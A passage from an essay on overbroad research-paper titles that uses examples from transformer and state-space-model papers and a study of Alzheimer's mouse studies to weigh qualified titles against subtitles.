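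A title that kept attention as the subject, such as "Linear attention with a decay mask is an SSM", would be easier to get wrong. A decay mask in the ordinary sense could give a token a weight of 1, then 1/2 one step later, 1/3 two steps later, and so on. But in the duality, the mask is a product of one factor per step, so if every token has a weight of 1/2 after one step, it must have 1/4 after two. No SSM with a fixed-size state can reproduce the first pattern for texts of every length.

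The title about append-only memory is true of ordinary softmax attention, and it's the only replacement in the table that most outsiders could follow. It also makes the result sound less surprising than "differentiable neural computers" does, which is probably fair. For the Bayesian paper, changing the verb to "perform" fixes the confusion between a network and an algorithm. The eight-word title "Sigmoid transformers can do exact inference on trees" would describe the result accurately, except that it omits the limit in the attention step. The word "can" is important because only particular weights work.

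### Costs, and whether a subtitle is enough

The evidence on title length is weak, so one or two extra words are unlikely to reduce a paper's citations by much. Leaving out a familiar word may matter more. "SSMs with scalar decay are masked linear attention" doesn't mention transformers, so someone scanning search results for work on transformers could easily miss it.

Qualified titles may also attract less attention outside the field. In the Alzheimer's study, papers that left mice out of their titles averaged 18.8 tweets each, compared with 9.7 for papers that mentioned them. The titles may not have caused this difference, because researchers might be more likely to leave out mice when they think a result matters for people. Still, researchers may prefer broader titles because they expect them to get more attention, and journal rules alone may not prevent this. Eight of the 156 journals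 in the study required the species in the title, but they published 11 of the papers that omitted it.

Even an unfamiliar qualifier such as "linear" or "scalar" shows that a claim has a limit, which partly answers the further objection that these words mean nothing to the outsiders they are supposed to protect. An ordinary word can show the limit more clearly. "Some transformers are SSMs" is true, only one word longer than the original, and anyone who knows what a transformer is can see that it doesn't cover all of them. Specialists would still need a subtitle, though, to learn which transformers it covers.

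If a subtitle states a paper's scope, reference lists can show it. Tang and Xie list the 2020 paper under its full title, including "with linear attention". People often drop the subtitle elsewhere, as Dao and Gu did in their footnote. The reading list in *M3 — Linear attention is fast weights* also drops it, but restores the qualifier by giving the paper as "Linear Transformers (Transformers are RNNs)".

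The subtitle also has to limit the main title's claim, which the 2020 subtitle doesn't clearly do. "The Case of Causal Linear Attention" would limit it for readers who see the full title, but those who see only the main title need the qualifier before the colon.
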